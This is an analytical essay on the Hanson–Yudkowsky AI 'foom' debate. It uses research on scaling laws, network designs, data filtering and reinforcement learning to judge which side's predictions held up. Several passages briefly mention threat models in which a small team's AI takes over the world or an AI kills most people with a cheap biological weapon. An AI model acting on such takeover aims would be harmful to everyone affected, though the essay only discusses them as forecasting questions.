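1a3orn's argument about compute starts with AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. Its builders wrote their code for graphics chips, so they could train a much larger network than before in about a week. 1a3orn says the compute used in machine-learning projects then doubled every six months until 2020, and that nearly every doubling was important to the improvement that came with it. Someone who believed that a 2008 desktop could run a human-level mind would not have expected this. Yudkowsky told Ngo in 2021 that the reliance on compute was "very much due to cognitive limitations of the researchers". That may be true, but nobody can check it until someone finds a method that needs less compute.

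One of 1a3orn's readers defended Yudkowsky by imagining that someone had sent either a shipment of modern AI chips or the paper that introduced the transformer back to 2008. The reader thought the paper would have produced faster progress, because researchers had no good use for so much compute until they had the right algorithms. Another reader pointed out that a laptop can run a good language model once somebody else has trained it. 1a3orn answered that models small enough for a laptop were much worse than the leading ones and could not keep learning, whereas Yudkowsky had been talking about a mind that could.

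The outcome of the dispute over human content depends on which systems are the better guide to general intelligence. AlphaGo Zero used no human games, while GPT-4, OpenAI's successor to GPT-3, learned from a large share of everything people have written. 1a3orn thinks Hanson probably comes out slightly ahead if language models are the better guide. As a sign of where the effort goes, 1a3orn cites the paper on Google's language model PaLM 2, which credited 18 people for work on data, more than for architecture but fewer than for computing infrastructure. Counting names is a crude measure, since one person's idea can matter more than 18 people's work on data.

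The number of insights is even harder to score. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in an interview that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in a hundred little ways, which is how Hanson expected progress to happen. A reader thought the main difference was more compute, along with the engineering needed to use it, and was willing to bet that within two or three years somebody would match GPT-4 with very simple code and at most two new insights. The two descriptions are compatible if the hundred little improvements made the extra compute usable. In that case neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky gets much credit for predicting the step, because Hanson expected small improvements to add skill and Yudkowsky expected insights to make scale unnecessary.

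### Predictions that are hard to find

1a3orn searched the collected debate for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and did not find the argument about a Car Design Cortex. Yudkowsky did argue in the debate that human-level AI would have to be broad. He wrote that an AI that could replace people in biological research would need a whole mind that could learn many other jobs, just as an economy that can make toasters must also be able to make light bulbs. But a broad system may still be complicated. His guess of about ten insights doesn't imply a simple design either, since a few principles explain how to steer a rocket, yet rockets are complicated.

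A word search can miss an argument phrased differently, and Yudkowsky may have made this one somewhere else. His account of Hanson's view has better support. Davis quoted Hanson as calling it "pure fantasy" that anyone could create human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical design. Language models have made that claim look rash. Hanson could still reply that human writing is not raw data, because people have already sorted the world into words, explanations and arguments. But that wouldn't justify his forecast about Cyc, in which he specifically named ordinary human writing as the harder material.

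Davis did not treat these quotations as a proper test of either man. He wrote that judging afterwards which view is "less surprised" by events is not much harder than inventing reasons for the view. Another reader compared the skill of writing things that later look like correct predictions to astrology. 1a3orn reached a similar conclusion after searching 700 pages for clear forecasts, and advised readers to ignore anybody who boasts of a great record without naming specific predictions. The warning applies most strongly to the last three rows of the table, where the outcome is fairly clear but it is hard to establish what each man had predicted.

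### Who did better overall?

1a3orn put Hanson slightly ahead, but thought that giving great weight to Cyc might make the two men even. 1a3orn also credited Hanson for relying on ideas that had already led to successful predictions. Hanson based his forecasts that designs would converge and improvements would spread on ordinary economics, while Yudkowsky based his forecasts about compute on his own theory of human evolution. Other readers thought Yudkowsky did better. One granted that Yudkowsky had been wrong to dismiss large-scale versions of simple neural networks, but thought his other arguments needed only repairs and did not know how to defend Hanson's position at all.

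In a 2022 forum discussion, a reader expressed amazement that anyone could think the past decade of deep learning had vindicated Hanson. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, agreed that Hanson did not come out of the debate well, because he had favoured Cyc and put too much faith in large numbers of separate modules. But Garfinkel thought Hanson's general emphasis on compute and content was closer to the truth than Yudkowsky's view. He found it hard to defend the idea that a team with mid-2000s computers could have a few deep insights in a basement and build an AI that took over the world. At the least, he wrote, the arguments had not been strong enough to justify much confidence in it. The reader also objected to calling Yudkowsky's own early design for a mind wrong just because neural networks look different, since Yudkowsky had never said that neural networks could not work. Garfinkel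 answered that, as far as he had seen, nobody had built anything significant on that design.

Christiano gave a similarly divided verdict in a comment on Jotto999's post. He thought Yudkowsky had been unusually good on whether AI engineering would be general or specific to each field, and Hanson about average. But the debate had been about whether a small group could take over the world, and by 2022 leading projects cost billions of dollars. He said people were now mostly asking whether a $10 trillion company could suddenly grow to $300 trillion, which he considered a different question from whether nine people could do the same.

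Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed about the size of teams. He thought OpenAI had about 30 employees when it released GPT-2 and perhaps 60 at the time of GPT-3, and that small software teams often beat large ones. Ten months later Davis counted 290 names on OpenAI's list of contributors to GPT-4. Habryka accepted this as evidence against him and said he had already become less confident, though he still expected some small groups to stay within a year of the leaders. He also objected to measuring the danger in dollars, arguing that an AI could kill most people with a cheap biological weapon without first becoming rich. This argument gives a reason to fear a capable AI but doesn't show that a small team could build one.

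One LessWrong reader rejected the idea that the two men's views sit on a single line, where reality might fall beyond Yudkowsky's end, and argued that the success of deep learning contradicted both of them in different ways. That fits the scorecard better than a win for either side. Yudkowsky was closer on how general one design could be, and Hanson was closer on how much data, compute and organised effort it would need.

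### Hanson's complexity test

In 2017, Hanson proposed testing the dispute by looking at how complex AI systems turn out to be when they are both powerful and broad. AlphaGo Zero was too narrow to count, but language models are broad enough.

How complex a model like GPT-3 is depends on whether one measures its code or its weights. A programmer can write its design and training procedure in a few hundred lines, or perhaps 30 kilobytes, though this relies on standard software libraries, and training the model on thousands of chips takes much more code. At two bytes each, GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up 350 gigabytes, more than ten million times as much. Yudkowsky can point to the code and say that a short, general recipe produced a wide range of abilities without a team of specialists for each one, while Hanson can reply that the weights show the finished system is full of detail, as he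 had said of minds and cities.

A better measure than either may be the length of everything needed to recreate the model. With enough compute, anyone with GPT-3's code and training text could produce a model much like it, so the weights need not count separately. But the text has to count, and GPT-3 was trained on roughly a terabyte of it. Recreating AlphaGo Zero takes only the code and the rules of Go, however many weights the network has. By this measure AlphaGo Zero was simple, as Yudkowsky said. A language model also needs text that people wrote over centuries, so only its code is simple.

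This measure supports Hanson's emphasis on content, but it weakens his argument that one more simple tool could not give a team a decisive lead. He argued this on the grounds that the main difficulty is managing complexity. In a language model, the training procedure organises most of the detail, and programmers never have to understand it, so one simple tool can go much further than Hanson expected. His doubts about foom must then rest on the data and compute that a team with a better tool would still need. Those needs would limit the team less if the better tool required much less of both.

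GPT-3's design hardly differed from GPT-2's, which fits the trend of growing ability without growing complexity that one of Hanson's readers had wanted to see in 2017. Later models fit it less clearly, because developers have added further stages of training and connected the models to search engines and programs that run code. The same reader had described the alternative as ordinary software development, in which programmers keep adding subsystems and covering special cases. Current products show some of both, since a single large network provides most of their ability but runs inside a growing amount of conventional software.

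## How much of a language model's ability comes from its architecture, its data and its compute?

OpenAI never published the code that trained GPT-3, so any estimate of the relative sizes of its code, weights and data is partly guesswork. A smaller, fully public model is easier to measure. In October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released *nanochat*, a set of programs for building a simple chatbot from scratch. *Build a ChatGPT Clone for $100*, a guide to the project, gives the code's length as about 8,300 lines, or 334 kilobytes. Karpathy's 32-layer version has 1.9 billion weights, which take up 3.8 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than 11,000 times as much as the code. It trained for about 33 hours, at a cost of roughly $800, on 38 billion tokens (words and parts of words). At about four and a half bytes a token, that is some 170 gigabytes of text, or half a million times the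 size of the code.

We can learn little from these ratios about where the model's ability comes from, because changing one setting changes them. The programmer Simon Willison describes a version of nanochat with 561 million weights that takes four hours and about $100 to train. It uses the same code but has fewer layers and trains on less text.

Neither the architecture nor the data can do anything alone. Before training, the network's weights are random and it produces gibberish, while 170 gigabytes of text on a disk can't answer a question. The model's ability therefore can't be divided into a share from each, just as a rectangle's area can't be divided into a share from its length and a share from its width. But researchers can measure how the ability changes when they vary the design, the text or the compute and hold the other two fixed.

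### Size and data: the Chinchilla scaling law

Training a transformer takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so the training compute is roughly *C* = 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens. For Karpathy's larger model, this comes to 4.3 × 10^20 operations. A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger network and more text.

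In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind studied this choice by training more than 400 transformers, with 70 million to 16 billion weights, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then built a model called Chinchilla in line with their results, which gave its name to the formula they fitted:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*L* is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token in new text. It is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. *E* is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited training text, since nobody can predict writing perfectly. *A* and *B* set how much loss comes from having too small a network and too little training text, and α and β set how quickly each loss shrinks as *N* and *D* grow.

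Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that DeepMind's constants were wrong. They recovered 240 of the original results by reading the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, then fitted the formula again. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had made the error worse. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per weight as the best use of compute, although Chinchilla itself had used 20. With the corrected constants the best ratio is about 20, and the formula becomes:

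*L*(*N*, *D*) = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*^0.3478 + 2085.43/*D*^0.3658

Some of these numbers are still uncertain. The standard error of *B* is 1,293, more than half its value. The recommended ratio is more certain. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested how much various changes to the original analysis would affect the ratio, and confirmed it.

Karpathy's model is a convenient example because it has exactly 20 tokens per weight. The results are only illustrative, since the constants depend on the text and on how a program cuts it into tokens. With *N* at 1.9 billion, the second term is 0.29, and with *D* at 38 billion, the third is 0.28. The total is 2.38, which means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 9%. The table compares this with two other ways of using the same compute.

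| Weights | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190 million | 380 billion | 0.64 | 0.12 | 2.57 |
| 1.9 billion | 38 billion | 0.29 | 0.28 | 2.38 |
| 19 billion | 3.8 billion | 0.13 | 0.65 | 2.60 |

The lopsided models waste most of their compute. A balanced model could match the 19-billion-weight one with about a sixth as much. Neither size nor text can fully make up for a shortage of the other. Even an infinitely large network trained on 38 billion tokens could not get the loss below 2.10, and neither could a network with 1.9 billion weights trained on unlimited text. More compute helps because it allows both a larger network and more text, so the amount available limits how much content a network of a given design can absorb.

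Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had used an earlier scaling law to recommend spending most additional compute on larger networks, and GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per weight. Developers now use far more data per weight. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) reports that the median model with 1 to 10 billion weights is trained on 1,040 tokens per weight. A larger network trained on less data could reach the same loss with less training compute, but a smaller network is cheaper to run each time somebody uses it.

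The formula has no term for text quality and applies to one network design. Its constants change when the text quality or the design changes. Besiroglu and colleagues mention an earlier finding by researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, that better text lowers the ideal number of tokens per weight. Researchers have to vary design and text quality separately to find out what each contributes.

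### What changes when the network design changes?

Before transformers, the best language models were usually recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and keep a fixed-size memory of what came before. The most common kind was the LSTM, a 1997 design that OpenAI Five used for Dota 2. A transformer instead uses attention to draw on every earlier token directly, but the computation this requires grows with the square of the text's length. State-space models such as Mamba return to a fixed-size memory, in a form that can be trained efficiently on modern chips. Hybrid models combine state-space layers with attention layers.

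*An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) compared a transformer with two versions of Mamba, each with about 8 billion weights and trained on the same 1.1 trillion tokens. The three models' average scores on five tests of common sense and simple science were within one percentage point of each other. They were also tested on MMLU, a set of four-choice exam questions in many subjects, with five solved examples in the prompt. The transformer scored 46%, while the Mamba models scored 28% and 29%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

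More training removed most of this apparent effect of design. After 3.5 trillion tokens, the transformer scored 50% and the newer Mamba 49%. Mamba's score had risen by almost 20 points with the extra text, more than the largest gap between the two designs. The longer runs also used a different learning rate and batch size, so the extra text may not account for all of the gain. Mamba still struggled to look up a number in a long phone book, however much text it had seen, because its memory has a fixed size. A hybrid with only four attention layers out of 56 beat the transformer on all twelve standard tests, by 2.65 points on average.

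In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues measured how such differences change with scale. They trained a transformer, a recurrent network and a hybrid on identical text at seven sizes, from 60 million to 1 billion weights, and fitted a Chinchilla-style law to each design. The exponents α and β did not differ reliably between designs. When they set both exponents to 0.22 for every design, *B* was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. Because the exponent on *D* is so small, this 12% difference means the hybrid needs over 40% fewer tokens to reduce the term *B*/*D*^β to the same level.

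They then trained a 7-billion-weight hybrid on up to 6 trillion tokens and compared it with Olmo 3, a transformer of nearly the same size. The hybrid reached the transformer's loss with 35% fewer tokens and its MMLU score with 49% fewer. The comparison was not perfectly matched, because the team had made small changes to the training settings. On tests not used to develop Olmo 3, the hybrid did better on two and slightly worse on two. They project that a hybrid would need 1.3 times fewer tokens at 1 billion weights and 1.9 times fewer at 70 billion, but these estimates are very uncertain. At 10^22 operations, their 95% range for the difference in loss includes zero.

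The hybrid's advantage may come from combining recurrent layers with attention. Recurrent layers are good at tracking something that changes step by step, such as the value of a variable in a program, while attention is good at finding an item that appeared earlier. Merrill and colleagues built small programming puzzles that require both, and only the hybrid solved the hard ones. Ai2, the institute that built the Olmo models, later compared the models' predictions token by token. The hybrid did best on words that carry meaning and on pronouns whose reference depends on following the story. It had almost no advantage when the next words repeated an earlier phrase.

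Changing the recurrent layers matters less. *Flash PD-SSM* (2026) compares four 3-billion-weight hybrids that differ only in their recurrent layers. Their average scores range from 58.1% to 59.7%.

So replacing the transformer with the best alternative, trained on the same text, helps somewhat less than doubling the data would. That is a useful saving on an expensive training run, but far too little to let a small project catch up with a large one. The hybrid design has also spread quickly. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* describes how early alternatives to the transformer faded after 2023, partly because they were awkward to train and performed poorly at larger scale, and how hybrids now seem to be "getting adopted everywhere at once". Developers in China and the United States had released large hybrids before Ai2 finished its comparison.

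### What changes when the training text changes?

In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) set up the opposite experiment. They fixed the network, the training code and the number of training tokens, and let researchers change only the text. Everyone could choose from the same pool of 240 trillion tokens from web pages collected before 2023 by the non-profit Common Crawl. The team ran 416 training experiments of its own, with models from 412 million to 6.9 billion weights.

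Most of the improvement came from a simple filter. Li and colleagues trained a small classifier on about 400,000 documents, half of them examples of good text and half ordinary web pages. They used it to score the whole pool and kept the tenth that looked most like the good examples. The choice of examples mattered a great deal. With Wikipedia articles as the examples, the resulting model scored 35.7 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. With answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, it scored 41.0.

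The table compares the resulting dataset with FineWeb-Edu, another filtered collection of web pages. All the models have about 7 billion weights. The table also includes Llama 2, which Meta trained on private data with its own method, as a reference point.

| Training text | Tokens | Score on 22 tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 140 billion | 38.7 | 26.3% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 280 billion | 41.9 | 37.3% |
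| DataComp-LM's best set | 140 billion | 44.1 | 38.3% |
| DataComp-LM's best set | 280 billion | 48.9 | 50.8% |
| Llama 2's private set | 2 trillion | 49.2 | 45.8% |

The model trained on the better dataset slightly outscored the one trained on FineWeb-Edu with half as many tokens, so the better text helped at least as much as doubling the compute. The model also scored higher than Llama 2 on MMLU with about a seventh of the compute. These effects are larger than those of any of the swaps between modern network designs.

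To check whether the filter had let in test questions, Li and colleagues looked for pages that contained an MMLU question and one of its answer options, cut the matching passages, and retrained the model. Its score rose slightly, from 51.8% to 52.7%. But a filter that selects clear answers to questions will also select text that resembles the tests, and the resulting models were weaker at mathematics and programming until the team added text on those subjects.

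Human ratings of quality were poor predictors of which documents would help a model. Adding Wikipedia, books and scientific papers improved weaker datasets but lowered the score of the best one, from 31.1 to 29.9 in a test with smaller models. These results fit poorly with Lenat's faith in experts to select knowledge, but they don't contradict Hanson's broader claim about the value of content.

Developers of larger models also credit their data, but their reports rarely isolate its effect. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the model of that name matches the earlier V4-Pro before any later training, while using far fewer weights on each token. DeepSeek attributes this partly to better selection of training text, but it also changed the network and added images to the training data, so outsiders cannot tell how much each change contributed. Size still seems to matter, particularly for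 knowledge. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reported a large gap between the company's smaller and larger models on factual questions, which DeepSeek expected because more weights can retain more facts.

### How researchers divide up past gains

Researchers compare improvements by their compute-equivalent gain. A new method that reaches the same performance with a third of the compute has a gain of 3×. Anson Ho and colleagues made the best-known estimate for the whole field in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), using more than 200 published test results from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 90% range of 2 to 22 months. Over the whole period, the gain was about 22,000×.

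*Algorithmic progress in language models*, a summary written for the research group Epoch AI, attributes 60–95% of the improvement in language models to greater compute and more training data, and 5–40% to new algorithms. This is close to the view the writer Gwern Branwen had put forward in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* in 2022. Rereading old papers, Branwen found that many elaborate designs had gained a small advantage and then disappeared, while other researchers had the right idea but too little compute or data to make it work. Good ideas still needed compute, though Yudkowsky had expected them to replace it, and more compute did not make bad ideas work.

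Ho and colleagues got the figure of 22,000× by counting as algorithmic progress any improvement that growth in compute and datasets could not explain. This includes a new network design, a better training schedule and a better choice of web pages. Two later lines of work have tried to find out what makes up the figure.

#### One large idea that needed compute

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, began by removing improvements one at a time from a small modern transformer. Most were worth less than 2×. The gains also overlapped, so multiplying them overstated the transformer's advantage. The product predicted that it would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but a direct comparison gave only 7.9. Even after the researchers added published estimates for changes they had not tested, their total was far below 22,000×.

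They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grows with compute. For each design they fitted the formula *L* − 1.9 = *A*/*C*^α, where *L* is the loss, *C* is the compute, *A* is a constant and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can remove. The exponent α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. For the LSTM to match the transformer's loss, its compute must grow as the transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore multiplies its advantage, the ratio of the LSTM's compute to its own, by 10^0.39, or about 2.4.

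In the experiments, this advantage rose from 7.9× among weaker models to 29× among better ones. Extrapolating to the compute of leading models in 2023 gives a gain of 352× from the switch from LSTMs to early transformers. Moving from Kaplan's recommended balance of model size and training text to Chinchilla's multiplied the gain by another 3.7, and everything else in the calculation multiplied it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360×. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the switch to transformers accounted for 72% of the total.

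This is good evidence for Yudkowsky's belief that a single idea can contribute more than all the small ones combined. But the idea was of little use without a lot of compute. A researcher with a small machine would have seen perhaps an eightfold gain, and Gundlach and colleagues point out that some future idea might even look worse than existing methods until someone tries it at large scale. That favours big, well-funded projects over the small team in Yudkowsky's original scenario. Google also published the transformer in 2017, and its rivals built on it within about a year.

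The figure for 2023 is very sensitive to small changes in the assumptions. The largest network in the experiments had 29 million weights, and the calculation extends the results to roughly 100,000 times as much compute. If the difference between the two exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, with the measured results at the small end unchanged, the total would be 485× or about 36,000×. Nobody had spent years tuning LSTMs for large amounts of web text, so better tuning might also have narrowed the gap. The finding that transformers improve faster with scale is more believable than the size of the estimate, since earlier work on speech had found the same thing.

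The transformer may also be unusual among architectural advances. A transformer without most of the refinements made since 2017 had a scaling exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern version's. Merrill and colleagues found no reliable difference in exponents between transformers and hybrids. If most later ideas only save a constant fraction of compute, the field has had one advance of this kind in about a decade.

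The measured rate of progress even depends on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large transformers, each divided into "experts" so that only part of the network processes each token. Their efficiency seems to improve by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, because the gap widens with every increase in compute. But it does not improve at all compared with ordinary transformers, because dividing the network into experts gives a roughly constant 2× gain. Forecasters who extrapolate the faster rate may be attributing gains to new ideas that actually come from growth in compute.

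#### Was it the data?

Beren Millidge offered a different explanation in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Qwen3, a Chinese model released in 2025, has almost the same design and training method as Llama 2 from 2023, yet it performs far better. Millidge credited its training data, which contains more text and much more mathematics, programming and worked questions. Companies that supply such material were each earning around a billion dollars a year, partly by paying doctors and scientists to write problems and explain their answers. Millidge compared this to the age of expert systems, when programmers tried to write down specialists' knowledge as rules, except that experts now supply examples from which the model learns the rules.

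This partly revives Lenat's programme, since people are again writing down knowledge for a machine that cannot get enough of it elsewhere. But Millidge relied on experience in the field and ran no experiment. To settle the matter, Millidge suggested training old and new designs on old and new text with the same compute to see where the gains come from.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), by the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han, reports such an experiment. They took a public training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's, and the datasets from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered selection from the web. They trained models on different combinations of recipe and dataset and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. At their largest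 compute budget, 10^19 operations, six years of better data helped as much as multiplying compute by 12.0, and six years of better recipes as much as multiplying it by 3.7.

Patel and Han concluded that the two kinds of gain are mostly independent, because adding a recipe's effect to a dataset's effect explained 88% of the differences in scores. Their other figures suggest more overlap. The separate gains of 12.0× and 3.7× multiply to 44×, but when Patel and Han changed the recipe and the dataset together, efficiency rose by only 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. The small improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested also produced a smaller combined gain than the product of their separate gains.

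The experiment is also very small. Its largest budget was about a fortieth of what Karpathy spent on his $800 model. Patel and Han think that careful filtering may matter most for small networks, which have limited capacity, while large ones can still benefit from mediocre text. A developer who discards 90% of the web also has to repeat the remainder many times in a long training run, and a model learns less from repeated text. The tests also favored some datasets over others. The Pile, a varied 2020 collection that includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because the tests covered none of these.

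The two studies disagree less than they appear to. Patel and Han's comparison starts in 2019, two years after the transformer was introduced, so it excludes the largest gain in the other study. Gundlach and colleagues did no experiments on data and left it out of their total. Both found that later changes to the transformer save only modest amounts of compute in small models. Together, the results suggest one large advance in network design by 2017, after which better text contributed more than better designs, at least at small scale.

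In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho accepts much of this criticism of earlier estimates, including one Ho led. Ho's best guess is that the compute needed for a given ability falls about tenfold each year when later stages of training are included, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. At a tenfold rate, six years would bring a millionfold gain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out nearly six years apart, and Ho finds it hard to believe that the differences between their designs could explain so large a gain. Ho thinks better data and a few ideas that help at large scale both contributed, but isn't sure that they explain the whole gain.

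### Where the three factors run together

Compute-equivalent gains leave out one of designers' main tasks, which is making large networks trainable. A large network can fail to train because its weights grow out of control or its chips run out of memory. Patel and Han argue that much research on network design has gone into preventing such failures so that developers could use more compute. Such an improvement may save no compute in a small model that would have trained anyway. Their figure of 3.7× therefore probably understates what design contributed to the leading systems, and some of what Ho and colleagues credited to compute depended on new designs.

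"Better data" is just as hard to place in the old dispute. DataComp-LM added no human knowledge to the pool of web pages it started with, and its best dataset leaves out most of that pool. The improvement came from running hundreds of trials to find out which pages help a network learn. In Hanson's terms, this looks more like many small innovations in using content than like additional content. It still supports his expectation that progress would come from getting many details right. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Patel and Han cite, noted that AI systems could run such trials, so progress from data might speed up greatly if they take over the work.

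The way a system uses text also affects how much it needs. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* compares a variant of the transformer with the ordinary kind when text is limited. The variant saved compute at every budget tested, but only when it had more than about 75 unique tokens per weight. With less text, the same design change could bring no benefit. The percentage of ability credited to architecture would therefore depend on the dataset. It would also depend on the kind of learner, since people become fluent on a tiny fraction of the text that any of these networks needs.

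Training on the output of other models makes the effects of architecture, data and compute even harder to separate. In distillation, a small network learns to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of an earlier language model called BERT for about 3% of the training compute. That is a thirtyfold gain in efficiency only if we leave out the compute spent on BERT, without which DistilBERT could not have existed. DataComp-LM's filter also depended on an earlier model, because many of its examples of good text were answers written by GPT-4. Developers record such material as data, but its quality depends on the design, compute and human writing that went into the earlier model.

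## Can models trained on human text go beyond what humans have written?

A network trained only to imitate a larger one, as DistilBERT was, rarely surpasses the larger one. Language models learn by predicting human writing, so they too might stop improving near the limit of what people know. Such a limit would make content matter even more than Hanson claimed, since no system could get ahead of the rest of the world by thinking alone.

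### Why human text might be a ceiling

In pretraining, a model scores best by predicting what people wrote, right or wrong. Where most writers repeat a mistake, predicting the mistake scores better than predicting the truth. Facts that nobody has discovered don't appear in the text. Later training can only favour the best of what the model already produces. On this argument, more compute brings a model closer to the limits of human knowledge without taking it past them.

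Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, made a version of this case that draws on social science as well as computing. They compare large models to writing, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. In their account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants. They attribute the models' success less to their fairly simple algorithms than to libraries, the Web and the judgements of many thousands of paid raters. They think that large models, unlike people, can't explore a changing world and revise their ideas about it, that making the models bigger won't help, and that they will be least accurate in situations that are rare in their training data or entirely new.

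This view is close to Hanson's side of the dispute, but it doesn't quite establish that models can't go beyond what humans have written. One of Farrell and colleagues' own examples is a market price, which summarises more than any buyer or seller knows. They accept that models might find patterns "invisible to any particular human" and that this could help science. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi repeat that it is a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. A model could prove a new theorem without being such an agent, so their claim could hold even if models do go beyond human writing.

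In a 2023 essay, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky argued that language models are trained to predict text rather than imitate its writers, and that predicting text can take more ability than writing it. Researchers only have to report how their experiment came out, but a model that predicts the results section of their paper has to work out what would happen. He is right about the task, but such passages make up a tiny part of a model's training text, so they may have little influence on what it learns.

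### Training on answers that a program can check

Developers now add a stage of training, usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), that rewards correct answers rather than imitation. It needs problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or a coding task with a set of tests.

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, say eight. It picks its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
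2. The checker gives each attempt a reward *r* of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.
3. The training program compares each attempt with the group by calculating its advantage, *A* = (*r* − *m*)/*s*, where *m* is the group's average reward and *s* is the standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the weights to make every token in the attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and every token in the others less likely.
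5. The adjusted model writes new attempts at other problems, and the cycle repeats.

If two of the eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training doesn't score individual steps, so a mistake in a correct attempt is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem, and only repetition over many problems separates the two.

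DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek described in January 2025, is the best-known model trained this way. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, skipping the usual first stage of showing it worked solutions. The model's first-try accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its answers also grew longer, and it rechecked its work more often, although nobody had given it examples of doing so.

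R1-Zero's name recalls AlphaGo Zero, but that program began with random weights, while R1-Zero's base model had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training on human text made R1-Zero's first correct answers possible. In Go, one side wins every game however badly both play, so even a random network has something to learn from. But a random network given a mathematics problem would write gibberish. If it picked from 100,000 tokens at random, its chance of producing a particular ten-token answer would be one in 10^50, so it would practically never earn a reward.

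*Absolute Zero*, by Andrew Zhao and colleagues (2025), removed the human problems as well. A single model invented small programming puzzles and then tried to solve them. It had to find a program's output, an input that would give a certain output, or the program itself. A computer ran the code to check the answers. The model got no reward for inventing a puzzle that it always or never solved, and otherwise got more reward the harder the puzzle was, which favoured puzzles near the limit of its ability. A version with 7 billion weights that had already specialised in code gained about 15 points on mathematics tests, even though it had practised only on code. But it too started from a pretrained model, so only the last stage of its training did without human examples.

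### Does this training add ability or only draw it out?

Several of the researchers behind *Absolute Zero*, including Zhao, also worked on the most influential sceptical study. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether trained models can solve anything that their base models can't. Their measure, pass@*k*, counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is correct. When a model has probability *p* of succeeding on each try,

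pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. If further training only makes good answers more frequent, the base model should therefore catch up with the trained model as the number of tries, *k*, grows.

In mathematics, programming and visual problems, the models trained with reinforcement learning did better on the first try, but their base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of tries. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead at 128 tries. Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions to rule out lucky guesses. The base model had solved 25 of the hardest problems in a set of school arithmetic, and for 24 of them at least one solution was sound. They concluded that current reinforcement learning brings out what the base model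 can already do and even narrows it. But a small model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of tries tested, as the ceiling argument predicts, because it gained new content from a better model.

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation for the narrowing. If a model solves a problem once in eight tries, it is already almost certain to solve it at least once in 256, so further practice on that problem can't raise the score for 256 tries. But the practice does make the model's answers more alike, and the model then stops finding some of its rarer solutions. Chen and colleagues tracked problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row. Some became solvable during ordinary training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others,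 which hid the gain. They then concentrated training on problems that the model was failing. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by a model with 7 billion weights.

| Training | MATH-500, first try | MATH-500, 256 tries | AIME 2025, first try | AIME 2025, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 64.5 | 96.2 | 7.4 | 53.3 |
| Standard method | 77.5 | 93.0 | 10.8 | 46.7 |
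| Mostly on failed problems | 75.6 | 96.6 | 9.9 | 63.3 |

The gain over the base model in the last column is only three problems, since the AIME has just 30. On two other hard tests, the new method did no better than the base model at 256 tries. The explanation for the narrowing is more convincing than the evidence for new ability.

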